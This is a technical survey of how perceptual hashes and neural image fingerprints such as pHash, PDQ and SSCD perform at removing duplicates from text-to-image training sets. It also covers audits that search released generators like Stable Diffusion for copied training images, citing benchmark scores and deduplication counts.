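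Dalins and colleagues considered this an extreme case because the logo had many sharp colour changes. Lettering in the top left corner changed the fingerprint much less, even though it was up to half as long as the image's shorter side. Most of those copies had fingerprints within 10 bits of the original's.

As Ofcom had expected, the wavelet hash changed less than pHash when the small watermark was added, by an average of 2.9 of its 64 bits compared with 7.9 for pHash. Ofcom had expected pHash to be steadier under compression noise, but the wavelet hash again changed slightly less, by 0.2 bits compared with 0.3. This steadiness is of limited use in a large collection, because many unrelated photographs have the same wavelet hash.

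Some overlays that viewers cannot see still change an image's hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that embedding an invisible watermark moved the ISCC code of 62% of images past its match threshold. A training-set audit that relies on such a hash could therefore miss duplicates of a picture when one website has watermarked its copy and another has not.

### Colour and brightness

The two large tests of perceptual hashes did not include recolouring, so they don't show how often pHash or PDQ misses a recoloured image. An auditor has to judge the risk from how the hashes work. Both hashes ignore hue but can change when recolouring alters which areas are light or dark. Aubin and colleagues rely on SSCD to catch the colour and tone shifts that defeat pHash.

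For NeuralHash, *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) isolates colour changes by applying the adjustments of a standard photo editor to ImageNet's training images:

| Adjustment | Share of NeuralHash's bits that changed |
|---|---|
| Saturation | 1–2% |
| Hue | 10–15% |
| Brightness doubled | About 22% |
| Contrast doubled | About 37% |

The hue changes altered NeuralHash fingerprints about twice as much as McKeown and Buchanan's crop did, and doubling the contrast altered them more than mirroring did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photographs. Still, the order of the edits is the reverse of that for pHash, which doubled contrast should hardly affect. A neural hash can therefore handle crops better than a much simpler hash but do worse with an edit that barely affects the simpler one.

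Milder adjustments seem harmless. Sun and colleagues changed brightness and contrast slightly and found that neither NeuralHash nor SSCD missed a copy.

Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of SSCD on recoloured images in *Active Image Indexing*. They edited 10,000 images from a gallery of a million and checked how often the nearest gallery image was the original. They searched the gallery both exhaustively and with a coarse index, which stored each descriptor in 8 bytes and limited each search to one of 4,096 groups.

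| Edit | Original ranked first, exhaustive search | Original ranked first, coarse index |
|---|---|---|
| Hue shifted | 100% | 62% |
| Brightness halved | 100% | 73% |
| Brightness doubled | 100% | 28% |
| Contrast halved | 100% | 73% |
| Contrast doubled | 100% | 39% |
| Resized | 100% | 72% |
| Cropped | 100% | 14% |
| One to four edits at random | 90% | 13% |

With an exhaustive search, SSCD handled each edit in the table, including recolouring, when that edit was applied on its own. Its training included crops and colour changes, which makes this result less surprising. When edits were combined, SSCD failed to rank the original first for one query in ten.

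The coarse index lost many copies that the exhaustive search found, partly because even a small shift can move a descriptor into a group that the index doesn't search. Fernandez and colleagues chose this severe index to study the problem. A less severe index, which searched 32 of 512 groups and stored 32 bytes per image, ranked the original first for 92% of queries on average, compared with 45% for the coarse index and 99% for the exhaustive search.

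An auditor who tests a fingerprint with exhaustive search on a small sample cannot assume the same recall when searching a compressed index of billions of images. The loss in recall also depends on the edit, so a test with resized copies would greatly overstate how many cropped copies the index can find.

### Benchmarks that mix edits

People who reuse a picture often crop it, add text and save it again, and benchmarks imitate such combinations of edits. One benchmark, DISC2021, has a gallery of 1 million images and 50,000 queries. Of these queries, 10,000 are copies of gallery images, edited partly by software and partly by hand. Another million images are used for training and as the background collection for score normalization.

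The benchmark's measure is micro average precision. The software puts the candidate pairs from all queries into one list, sorted by similarity, and then calculates

$$\mu\text{AP}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(i)\,\Delta r(i)$$

*P*(*i*) is the precision among the first *i* pairs, and Δ*r*(*i*) is the increase in recall from pair *i*. Suppose there are four copies to find, and the list contains, in order, a copy, a false match, two more copies and another false match. The precisions at the three copies are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and each is multiplied by 1/4 because each copy adds a quarter of the recall. The fourth copy is missing from the list and adds nothing, so the result is 0.60, or 60 on the usual scale of 100. If both false matches were at the bottom of the list, the result would be 75.

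Kim and colleagues contrast micro average precision with macro average precision, which scores each query separately and then averages the results. The micro version also penalises a high similarity for a query that has no original in the gallery. It therefore rewards descriptors whose similarity scores are comparable across images, which auditors need if they use a single threshold.

The micro average precision scores in the table come from Pizzi and colleagues, except those for the small network, which come from Kim and colleagues. DINO is the general-purpose vision network that preceded DINOv2. Copydays is an older and smaller benchmark, with 157 original photographs and about 2,000 queries made by cropping, JPEG compression and stronger edits. Researchers usually add 10,000 unrelated photographs to its gallery.

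| Descriptor | DISC2021 | DISC2021 with score normalization | Copydays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2,048 numbers | 13.1 | 33.9 | – |
| DINO | 32.2 | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Kim and colleagues' small network, 256 numbers | 52.7 | 65.7 | 95.4 |
| SSCD | 61.5 | 72.5 | 98.1 |
| SSCD, larger network | 63.7 | 75.3 | 97.1 |

SSCD scores almost twice as high as DINO on DISC2021 but only about six points higher on Copydays. The Copydays gallery is about a hundred times smaller, so it contains far fewer look-alikes that could be confused with the original. A fingerprint that scores nearly perfectly on Copydays can still perform badly in a search of web images.

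Results on Copydays also show that good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold. On the most heavily edited queries, a finer-grained version of DINO nearly matched SSCD in macro average precision (86.1 versus 86.6). But over the whole benchmark, its micro average precision was 88.4, almost ten points below SSCD's.

Later descriptors have improved only slightly on DISC2021. Even the improved descriptor of Lu and colleagues is about level with SSCD after score normalization. Kim and colleagues aimed instead to save space, using a small network that produces 64 numbers per image. It scored 43.9, or 53.5 with score normalization, which is about what DINO achieved with more than twenty times as many numbers.

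Look-alikes lower the scores further. The NDEC benchmark extends DISC2021 with 24,252 queries, out of 49,252 in total, that closely resemble a gallery image but aren't copies of it, such as photographs of the same place at another time. When Kim and colleagues tested SSCD on NDEC, its score fell to 42.4, or 46.6 with score normalization. The remaining queries are also a different set from those in DISC2021, so look-alikes may not account for the whole drop. But normalization added only 4 points, compared with 11 on DISC2021, which suggests that subtracting a query's general resemblance to background images does little against one specific look-alike.

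In an output audit, such look-alikes are probably common. A model that has learned what a famous building looks like can draw it from a familiar angle without copying any particular photograph. NDEC's scores may therefore be a better guide than DISC2021's to the number of false accusations.

### From edited to redrawn images

The edits in these tests are geometric or photometric. They move, remove or cover parts of a picture, or change its colours, brightness or sharpness. Whatever remains still comes from the original file's pixels. An image generator starts from noise and produces every pixel from scratch, so a near-replica can have the same layout as the training image but slightly different eyes, lettering or folds in a dress. None of the tests measures how much such differences change a fingerprint.

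Among the edits, random noise is the closest to the errors a model makes when it reproduces a training image, but the match is poor. The Ann Graham Lotz portrait from Stable Diffusion differed from its training image by 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If those errors were independent from pixel to pixel, shrinking the picture for pHash would average 256 of them at a time and reduce the difference to about 0.002. But if the model had made a cheek or a patch of background uniformly lighter, neighbouring errors would have the same sign, and averaging would not remove them. Two near-replicas with the same overall error can therefore have quite different hashes.

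Shop templates resemble the logo tests in that part of the picture stays the same and the rest is new. However, the design on a printed T-shirt or shower curtain can fill much more of the frame than the 6% that made PDQ miss half of the police images. A design that fills half the picture is closer to a collage, which SSCD also handles poorly.

Sun and colleagues found that people who alter an image specifically to avoid a match can often defeat neural fingerprints that survive everyday edits. Text-to-image models aren't trained to avoid matches, but their training doesn't push them to keep the features that a fingerprint relies on either. A useful output audit therefore needs high recall on edited copies, but only tests on generated images can establish whether that is enough.

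## Duplicate searches in text-to-image training sets

In a controlled test, researchers make the edited copies themselves, so they know how many there are to find. Nobody knows this number for a web crawl, so developers who search real training sets for duplicates mostly report how many images each kind of matching removed. A few audits also check matches by hand or against a second method.

### What each step removed from MONET

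Aubin and colleagues built the MONET training set from 2.9 billion image-text pairs, most of them from LAION-2B and COYO, another large web collection. From these two sources, they dropped images that were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels or that a program rated as unattractive, which left about 91 million. They then added the smaller sources and searched the combined set of roughly 140 million images for duplicates.

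| Step | Images removed | Share of the images searched |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses and pHash, within each source | 19.7 million | 14% |
| Web addresses and pHash, across sources | 1.94 million | 1.6% |
| SSCD, cosine similarity of at least 0.75 | 5.22 million | 4.5% |

The SSCD step caught copies that had been mirrored, cropped, recoloured, watermarked or given a partly changed background. Some of these pairs differed in as many pHash bits as unrelated images do, so no pHash threshold could have separated them from false matches. The extra step also took fairly little computing time, since all the duplicate removal together used 2 to 3% of the 175,000 GPU hours that MONET required, while writing new captions used 79%.

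pHash failed on images with simple layouts. The unrelated pictures whose hashes were one bit apart included a bee and a coffee mug on uniform backgrounds, and a shoe and a memory card centred on white. Yet other groups at a distance of two bits contained copies that looked identical, and at four bits there were still re-encoded versions of one picture with slightly different colours. A stricter threshold would therefore lose real copies before it got rid of all the false matches.

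SSCD wrongly matched different images that shared a template. Two bar charts with the same design but unrelated titles and data had a similarity of 0.92, far above the threshold, although their pHashes differed in 20 bits. Two quotation cards with the same portrait but different text matched under both methods, with an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and a pHash distance of 4 bits. Requiring both methods to agree would remove the false match between the charts but not the one between the cards, and it would miss the crops and mirror images that SSCD was meant to find.

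Aubin and colleagues regard both template matches as errors, because such pictures could help a model learn to draw text. The match between the quotation cards is less clearly an error for a developer who mainly wants to prevent copying, because keeping both cards means training the model on the same portrait twice.

### What the removal counts leave out

The MONET figures don't show how much pHash added to exact matching. The first two rows of the table combine repeated web addresses with matching hashes, and an appendix to the paper attributes the same totals to pHash alone. There was also no separate search for byte-identical files, so identical copies at different addresses count as pHash matches even though a cryptographic hash would have found them. The developers of Nucleus-Image reported exact and perceptual matches separately, and in their crawl the perceptual hash removed about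 twice as many records as SHA-256.

The removal counts also depend on the order of the steps. SSCD searched only the images left by the earlier steps, so its 5.22 million removals are matches those steps had missed. It would probably have found most of the other 21.6 million if it had run first. The filters that ran before the duplicate search also removed copies without counting them as duplicates. For example, they removed thumbnails of large photographs for being too small.

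A removal count can't measure recall because it leaves out the copies that remain. The MONET figures do give a rough upper limit on recall for the first two steps, web addresses and pHash. If every removal was correct, the three steps found 26.9 million surplus copies, and the first two found 81% of them. Their recall would then be at most 81%, and lower if SSCD also missed copies. False matches by SSCD would raise this limit, but nobody has counted them.

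Aubin and colleagues inspected pairs on either side of the threshold and found that those below 0.75 were related but visibly different pictures, such as separate frames from one series. This inspection can miss copies, because they drew the pairs from each image's nearest neighbours according to SSCD. A photograph that fills a tenth of a collage may not be among the collage's nearest neighbours, in which case nobody would see the pair.

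### The 2023 search of LAION-2B

Webster and colleagues searched a much larger collection with a coarser fingerprint. LAION had already computed CLIP descriptors for its images, so the researchers only had to compress and compare the descriptors. Their largest count was 682 million duplicates, about a third of the collection.

They reported a precision of 91 to 92%, which measures how well the compressed search reproduces the uncompressed one. They took 100,000 images that the search had marked and checked whether the uncompressed CLIP descriptors agreed, using a threshold they had chosen by looking at examples. No person judged the matches, so if CLIP gives two different photographs of a handbag almost the same descriptor, the pair counts as a correct match. Even if every pair counted as correct were a true duplicate, a precision of 91% would mean that about 61 million of the 682 million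 marked images were not duplicates.

Webster and colleagues wanted to find many duplicates quickly on modest hardware, and they expected to miss some. Their figure is therefore good evidence that LAION-2B contained many duplicates, but a poor basis for estimating how many a search with a more accurate fingerprint would find. It is also several years old, and developers of newer training sets such as MONET remove duplicates before releasing the data.

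### Searching for known illegal images

Auditors also use the same kinds of hashes to search for known illegal images. They compare a collection with a list of hashes from an organisation that has already identified the images, rather than comparing the collection with itself.

LAION ran a search of this kind on LAION-5B in 2024 and released the cleaned version as Re-LAION-5B. It removed 2,236 links, about one in two million. That number is a lower limit on the illegal images in LAION-5B, because the lists contain only images that someone has found and reported.

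Aubin and colleagues filtered MONET by keeping an image from LAION-2B only if it also appeared in the "safe" English version of the revised release, Re-LAION. This removed 1.29 million images. Most of them must have been missing from the safe version for reasons other than the hash lists, which accounted for only 2,236 links in the whole of LAION-5B.

Aubin and colleagues also ran three classifiers to catch sexual content that is not on any list, and removed another 1.19 million images that at least one classifier flagged. They then looked through the 100 nearest neighbours, by DINOv2 descriptor, of each image in a small set of explicit examples and found no more harmful content. This kind of search can find images that are not already known, but only those that resemble the chosen examples.

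### Audits that compare hashing with other methods

A second method can find duplicates that a hash misses. In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) compared pHash with three general-purpose image encoders while building SEA-VL, a collection of pictures from Southeast Asian cultures. For each method, people judged whether the 50 pairs it ranked as most similar were duplicates.

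| Method | Judged to be duplicates | Images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| pHash | 2.0% | 48.7 |
| CLIP | 32.7% | 20.3 |
| Nomic Embed Vision | 48.7% | 21.7 |
| SigLIP | 59.3% | 3.9 |

People accepted about 30 of SigLIP's top 50 pairs as duplicates, but only about one of pHash's. This gap probably reflects the test more than how well pHash finds ordinary copies. If those 30 pairs had been the same photograph saved at different sizes, their pHashes would have been nearly identical, and pHash would have ranked them at the top too. They were more likely heavily edited copies or different pictures of one scene. Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe the advantage of larger encoders as better "scene identification".

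The sample is also small, and it measures precision only among the closest pairs. Cahyawijaya and colleagues then used Nomic Embed Vision, which was much faster than SigLIP, to reduce 1.72 million images from LAION and COYO to 1.27 million. Since about half of its closest pairs in the test were not duplicates, many of the 450,000 deleted images may have been distinct pictures. But the error rate could be lower in the larger set if it contained more true copies.

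Larson and Leach used CLIP, keypoints and text comparison to search for repeated pages in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Of the 40,000 test pages, 35.2% had a duplicate in the training set or shared a template with a page there. The rate was 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, but only 4% for handwritten pages. The true rates are probably higher, because the method missed about one in six matches among pairs they had judged by hand.

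They argue that perceptual hashing would substantially undercount these matches because scanner noise, distortion and different form entries all change a page's hash. The point about scanning is plausible, since a slightly tilted scan moves every line of text. The point about form entries is less convincing for pHash, which shrinks a page to 32 by 32 pixels and so loses most of the writing. In MONET, the two quotation cards with different text were only 4 bits apart. An auditor using pHash on text-heavy images therefore also has to watch for false matches between pages with similar layouts.

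*Dataset Collections* comes closest to measuring recall. It identifies 118,487 duplicate pairs among 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets. Its perceptual hash found 56,051 of these pairs (47%) when matching hashes could differ in at most 100 of 4,096 bits, and 44,727 of those had identical hashes. The researchers found the other 62,436 pairs by adapting the search to particular datasets and by tracing which datasets had reused scans from others.

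They also judged 5,000 pairs by hand, each consisting of a scan and its nearest neighbour in the search:

| Distance between hashes | Pairs checked | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit of 100 bits | 1,000 | 989 (99%) |
| Above the limit | 4,000 | 974 (24%) |

The limit thus gave very reliable matches but excluded many real ones. Some of the 974 missed pairs were different reconstructions of one scan or images taken at different stages after the patient received a contrast dye, so they would not count as copies under the stricter definition used for photographs.

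Some of the misses probably occur because the hash compares each value with the median. If more than half of a scan is air, the median falls among the air values, and slight noise in the original scan puts some of these just above the median and others just below it. If another dataset has raised all values below a certain limit to that limit, the air values become equal and the bits produced by noise disappear, so the two hashes differ. The hash has a similar weakness with photographs of products on white backgrounds.

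Counting matching pairs can make a collection look more repetitive than counting surplus images does. Ten copies of one scan form 45 pairs, but only nine copies need to be deleted to leave one. In the medical collection, the 118,487 pairs led to 40,635 deletions, or 7.2% of the scans.

The 47% recall and 99% precision don't transfer directly to a web crawl. Medical scans have fairly standard framing, and their copies differ in ways that photographs on websites do not. People who reuse web pictures mostly resize and recompress them, which pHash handles well, but they also crop them and add text. Even so, a strict perceptual hash can probably return almost entirely correct matches on a web crawl and still miss half of the duplicates. An auditor can discover this only by searching for copies with another method.

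Shops and chart makers reuse the same templates for many web images, which makes these images a closer parallel to the document audit. The number of duplicates an auditor finds among them depends heavily on whether the auditor counts a shared template as a match.

### Whether removing near-duplicates reduces copying

Heavily repeated images are good candidates when searching for copying. Webster and colleagues selected 100 of the most repeated images in LAION-2B, gave their captions to Stable Diffusion and generated nine pictures from each. They looked through several hundred of the results and found many apparently exact copies, including one of a picture that occurs more than 5,000 times in the data. But the model did not copy some other highly repeated images. Webster and colleagues suggest that copying may also depend on how varied and distinctive a repeated image's captions are.

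This association doesn't show what happens when a developer removes the repeats. Fine-tuning experiments such as *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) can vary how often a planted image occurs, but they start from an already trained model. Two developers have tested removing repeats for models trained on web images.

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI dealt with copying in its 2022 image generator. Researchers generated images for 50,000 captions from the training set, sorted them by similarity to the training images paired with those captions, and inspected the closest by hand. They found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Nearly all were simple graphics, and every copied image had near-duplicates in the training data. One clock face, for instance, appeared in many versions showing different times.

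OpenAI then used a neural network to find groups of similar images and kept one image from each group. To avoid comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of images, its researchers divided the collection into 1,024 clusters and searched only within each cluster. On a sample, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and repeating the search with five different clusterings found 97%.

Together, the five clusterings missed 3% of pairs. If each had missed a random 15%, all five would have missed only about one pair in 13,000. This suggests that the clusterings tended to separate the same pairs, presumably those with the least similar descriptors, which are likely to include the more heavily edited copies.

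OpenAI removed almost a quarter of the training images as duplicates. It then trained a model on the reduced set, repeated the test on 50,000 captions, and found no copies. It also compared each generated image with the entire training set, in case the model had reproduced an image paired with a different caption, and again found none.

Finding no copies in 50,000 attempts is strong evidence of a large reduction in copying, but the true rate could be as high as 0.006% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 12,000 captions in a training set of 200 million would produce a copy. The search also tested only one image per caption. Because OpenAI removed identical and similar images together, the result can't show which removals helped.

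Deleting variants such as the clock faces did no visible harm. OpenAI had worried that the model would lose useful information, so it trained two models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the reduced data. Human evaluators slightly preferred the images from the model trained on the reduced data. This result makes false matches in a training set less worrying, at least at the rate OpenAI's search produced them.

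*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, compared two models with the Stable Diffusion 2.1 architecture to separate the effect of near-duplicates from that of exact duplicates. One model's training data had only exact duplicates removed, while the other's also had images with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 removed.

They tested both models on the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, generating 500 pictures for each caption. A model that has memorized an image tends to produce it again from different random starts, so the developers looked for generated pictures that closely resembled one another:

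1. They cut every picture into 16 square tiles.
2. They measured the pixel distance between corresponding tiles of two pictures and kept the largest of the 16 distances. Two pictures with the same grey background therefore did not match if their subjects differed.
3. They linked two pictures if this distance was below 0.15.
4. They counted pictures as potentially memorized if they belonged to a group of at least 10 in which every picture was linked to every other.

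Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of potentially memorized examples to a fifth. The number also fell when the developers required larger or smaller groups. Exact duplicates had already been removed from the first model's training data, so this is direct evidence that a fingerprint that tolerates small differences can reduce copying more than exact matching does. Measuring the outputs by pixel distance was also sensible, because if the developers had used SSCD both to clean the data and to check the outputs, they could have missed the same kind of copy both times.

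The fivefold reduction may differ for ordinary prompts, because the developers chose the captions for which removing duplicates should help most. They also looked for repetition among generated pictures but didn't confirm that each one matched a training image. The tile rule excludes many template copies, because a new design on a memorized T-shirt makes at least one tile differ. The SSCD threshold of 0.5 is much looser than the 0.75 used for MONET, so the experiment doesn't show how much copying the stricter threshold would prevent.

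Aubin and colleagues compared a model trained on MONET with one trained on an equally large random sample of the unfiltered sources. The MONET model followed prompts better and made more attractive pictures. However, Aubin and colleagues did not measure copying, and the two training sets differed in much more than duplicates.

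## Searches for training images in the output of released models

Outside researchers can test a released image generator, but they rarely know what its developers trained it on. Stable Diffusion was an exception, because its training images came from LAION's public lists of links. In 2022 and 2023, three research groups used those lists to look for copied training images in the model's output. Most later audits reuse their prompts or methods.

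### A search for copied objects

Somepalli and colleagues first compared ten image descriptors on ten image collections to choose which to use. Five collections were existing retrieval benchmarks, where a correct match may be a second photograph of the same building or product. They built the other five from partial copies, made either by pasting squares or cut-out objects from one photograph into another or by keeping part of a photograph and having a diffusion model fill in the rest.

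The table gives mean (macro) average precision for four of the descriptors on five of the collections.

| Descriptor | Object or background pasted | Square pasted | Half kept, rest painted | Small square kept, rest painted | Buildings in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 67.0 | 89.8 | 99.9 | 96.1 | 45.8 |
| DINO, compared in chunks | 46.4 | 93.5 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 45.4 |
| Swin, an image classifier | 24.5 | 74.8 | 40.7 | 14.8 | 72.1 |
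| CLIP | 20.4 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 8.8 | 68.9 |

DINO and Swin had a mean rank of 4.1 across all ten collections, and SSCD had 4.2. But half of that average measures how well a method matches two photographs of the same thing, which an output audit should not count as copying. On partial copies, SSCD and DINO were far ahead. Even these tests are easier than a real audit, because the copied region keeps pixels from the original photograph.

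The chunks address a limit of comparing whole images. Suppose a generated picture combines a car from one training image with a tree from another, and its descriptor lies 30° from each of theirs, a cosine similarity of 0.87. The descriptors of the two training images are then at most 60° apart, so their similarity is at least 0.5, although the images have nothing in common. If those two descriptors were instead at right angles, they couldn't both have a similarity above 0.71 to the generated picture's descriptor, so a threshold of 0.75 would miss at least one of the sources.

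Somepalli and colleagues therefore split each descriptor into chunks, compared the corresponding chunks of two images, and kept the highest result:

$$s(x,y)=\max_k\; f_k(x)\cdot f_k(y)$$

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is chunk *k* of image *x*, the list of numbers that DINO computes for one small square of the picture. Two images match if any one chunk matches strongly, so a picture can match both the car photograph and the tree photograph even if those two don't match each other. This comparison also depends more on meaning and less on exact pixels than the whole-image version.

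For its main audit, "Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?" used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate pictures from the captions of 9,000 random training images, then compared them with 12 million training images. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to at least one training image. The paper describes a significant amount of copying above this threshold but doesn't treat every match as a copy, so 1.88% isn't a confirmed copying rate.

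Many of the copies were partial. When a prompt contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about a fifth of the pictures showed one particular sofa from the training data, with a new painting above it. Somepalli and colleagues use the term "reconstructive memory" for objects that match a training object in meaning but not pixel by pixel. *SolidMark* (2025), a paper on measuring memorization, uses "reconstructive memorization" more broadly, for any specific object or person that a model reproduces in a picture whose pixels differ greatly from those of every training image.

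None of the 9,000 generated pictures matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt. The matches were with other training images, so an audit that compared each picture only with the image its prompt came from would have missed them.

Images that matched a generated picture with a similarity score above 0.5 also had more duplicates, averaging 34.1 compared with 11.6 for a random image from the 12 million.

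The search probably missed many copies, because the 12 million images were less than 0.6% of the training data. For example, Stable Diffusion could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, but the matching training image was not among the images searched. The true rate can't be estimated by dividing 1.88% by 0.6%, which gives more than 300%. Pictures repeated often in the training data are more likely to appear in any sample of it, so searching a small sample can catch a large share of the generated images that copy them.

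Somepalli and colleagues also tested a released model that was trained on ImageNet and takes a category instead of a text prompt. They generated 100,000 images in 100 categories and found no significant copying, though the highest similarity score was close to 0.65. The highest-scoring categories, such as theatre curtains and bananas, were ones whose photographs all look much alike. A high score in these categories is weak evidence of copying unless someone also looks at the images.

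### A search for near-identical images

Nasr and colleagues used a much stricter definition and far more pictures. They used CLIP to find the 350,000 most duplicated images among the 160 million in Stable Diffusion's training set. They then generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, for a total of 175 million. To narrow these down, they looked for captions that kept producing the same picture.

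To compare two pictures, they used the tile test that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 later adopted:

$$d(x,y)=\max_{1\le k\le 16}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in T_k}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

*T*ₖ is the set of *n* pixel values in tile *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose two pictures share a grey background in 15 tiles and differ by 0.4 in the last one. The distance over the whole image is only 0.1 because the 15 identical tiles dilute the difference, but the tile distance is 0.4.

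A caption counted as suspicious if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were all close to one another. This threshold keeps false matches rare but misses pictures that the model copies only occasionally. If a caption produces a copy 1% of the time, 500 attempts give five copies on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about 3%. Yarkoni and colleagues found copied pictures that appeared fewer than ten times, some only once.

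Nasr and colleagues then compared the suspicious pictures with the training images. They found that the model had reproduced 94 training images to within a whole-image pixel distance of 0.15. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye, which raised the total to 109. The paper gives the number added by eye as 13, which would make the total 107. With either total, about 0.03% of the captions produced a copy. The search identified 50 copies before its first false match, and this number is sometimes misquoted as the total.

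The examples in the paper were very close copies, all with a distance below 0.05. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 produces a distance of about 0.02. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies, and products for sale another 17%. The model mostly copied images that occurred at least 100 times in the training set, but the choice of prompts favoured such images.

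The same method found more copying in Imagen, a Google model that was not public. Of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, 23 produced a memorized image. This 2.3% rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, because the 350,000 prompts used for Stable Diffusion included many with far fewer duplicates. A test on unusual training images is better evidence of a difference. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, all 3 of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images.

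A fixed pixel-distance threshold worked much less well on small pictures. Nasr and colleagues trained their own models on 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 and found that nearly all matches below 0.05 were blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. A generated sky at a distance of 0.06 from its nearest training image, and about as far from many others, scores around 2. A copied photograph at 0.07, with other training images at about 0.2, scores only around 0.7 despite its larger pixel distance. With this correction, they found 1,280 training images among about a million generated pictures.

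### A search for templates

Webster found a cheaper way to choose prompts. A memorized caption often gives a recognisable picture after a single denoising step, when other captions still give a blur. A score can therefore measure how much one step changes the starting noise:

$$\text{DCS}(c)=\lVert \sigma\epsilon-D(\sigma\epsilon,c)\rVert_2^2$$

Here σε is the starting noise and *D* is the network's estimate of the clean image for caption *c*. Webster calculated this score for the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images and kept the top 30,000. In a further check, Webster generated one-step pictures from four random starts and looked for edges that appeared in the same places each time. This took only four runs of the network per caption, compared with at least 8,000 to generate 500 finished pictures.

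Webster then sorted the copies into three kinds. An exact copy was visually near-identical, by pixel distance, to the image paired with the caption, though not necessarily an identical file. A retrieved copy closely matched a different training image, which a CLIP search had found. A template copy matched a training image only after a mask had hidden the region that varied.

| Model | Training set deduplicated? | Exact | Retrieved | Template |
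|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| RealisticVision, a fine-tuned version of it | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The text of the paper reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but its table lists four. The model's developers had used a perceptual hash to remove duplicates before training. Compared with version 1, exact and retrieved copies almost disappeared, while the number of templates fell by about half. This is consistent with the hash matching whole-image duplicates but failing to match many pictures that share a template. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hash.

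The counts do not measure how often the models copy training images. Webster tested DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney on prompts that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1, so the search was likely to miss images that those two models had memorized but Stable Diffusion 1 had not. For Midjourney, Webster tried about 100 prompts by hand and varied the number of denoising steps until a copy appeared, which makes copies easier to find than in normal use.

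The method also missed visible copies because pixel distance requires the pictures to line up. A slightly different crop or scale was enough to exclude a copy from the table. Webster suggested trying more flexible copy detection in future work.

Yarkoni and colleagues later looked for templates without using the training set. They collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirt", from shopping websites and added simple descriptions such as "blue" or "floral". They identified 67 templates in 11,400 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. These prompts are much closer to ordinary use than training captions are. The phrases occurred in about 0.05% of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion user prompts and 0.18% of 7.1 million Midjourney user prompts.

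### Which kinds of matching would have found the copies

No known output audit has used pHash or PDQ to look for copied training images. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* applies perceptual hashing to generated pictures, but to trace where a picture came from. The perceptual-hash column in the table below is therefore an estimate based on how these hashes respond to edits.

| Copies | Exact file match | Whole-image pixel distance | Perceptual hash | SSCD |
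|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: 109 near-identical images | None | 94 | Probably most, if the crops agree | Probably nearly all |
| Webster: exact and retrieved copies | None | All, by definition | Probably most, if the crops agree | Probably nearly all |
| Webster: templates | None | Few without a mask | Those with a small or similarly bright changed area | Many, but fewer where the new design fills the frame |
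| Somepalli and colleagues: about 170 matches | None | Only the whole-image copies | Few of the partial copies | All, because SSCD selected them |

A perceptual hash would work better in the search by Nasr and colleagues than its general weaknesses suggest. If an auditor compared each of the 175 million generated pictures only with the training image for its caption, an ideal 64-bit hash with a distance limit of 10 would produce about two false matches. Real hashes would produce more, but a person could still check them. The limit is also loose enough to allow for small differences between a generated copy and its original.

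Crops are the main obstacle. Stable Diffusion's training software cut a random square out of each non-square image. A memorized copy of a 3:2 photograph may therefore lack a third of the original, and its pHash would probably not match that of the whole photograph. The auditor would have to hash several square crops of every training image. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem with pixel distance and could have solved it only by trying every alignment.

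The matches found by Somepalli and colleagues are a harder case, because none of them was with the image whose caption was used as the prompt. Comparing 9,000 generated pictures with all 12 million training images takes about 10¹¹ comparisons. Even with an ideal hash, a limit of 10 differing bits would give roughly 1,000 false matches. A limit of 4 would give almost none, but few partial copies would be that close. SSCD tolerates the differences in partial copies better, but its perfect result in the table is circular, because the matches were selected for having SSCD scores above 0.5. Nobody knows how many copies among the 9,000 pictures scored below that.

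### Newer diffusion and flow models

The evidence for newer models consists mostly of examples and tests with old prompts. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared the output of released models with their nearest training images. Only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DDPM, an early diffusion model without text prompts, produced obvious copies. A million random pictures from DDPM contained copies of 99 training images. A search for obvious copies can easily miss templates, so this result doesn't contradict Webster's findings for other models.

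Yarkoni and colleagues took phrases that had produced templates in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three newer generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX schnell and Midjourney v6.1. The first two are flow models, which learn the direction to move from noise towards a picture rather than predicting the noise. All three still produced recognisable templates, though to a lesser extent than the older models. The paper gives examples but no rates.

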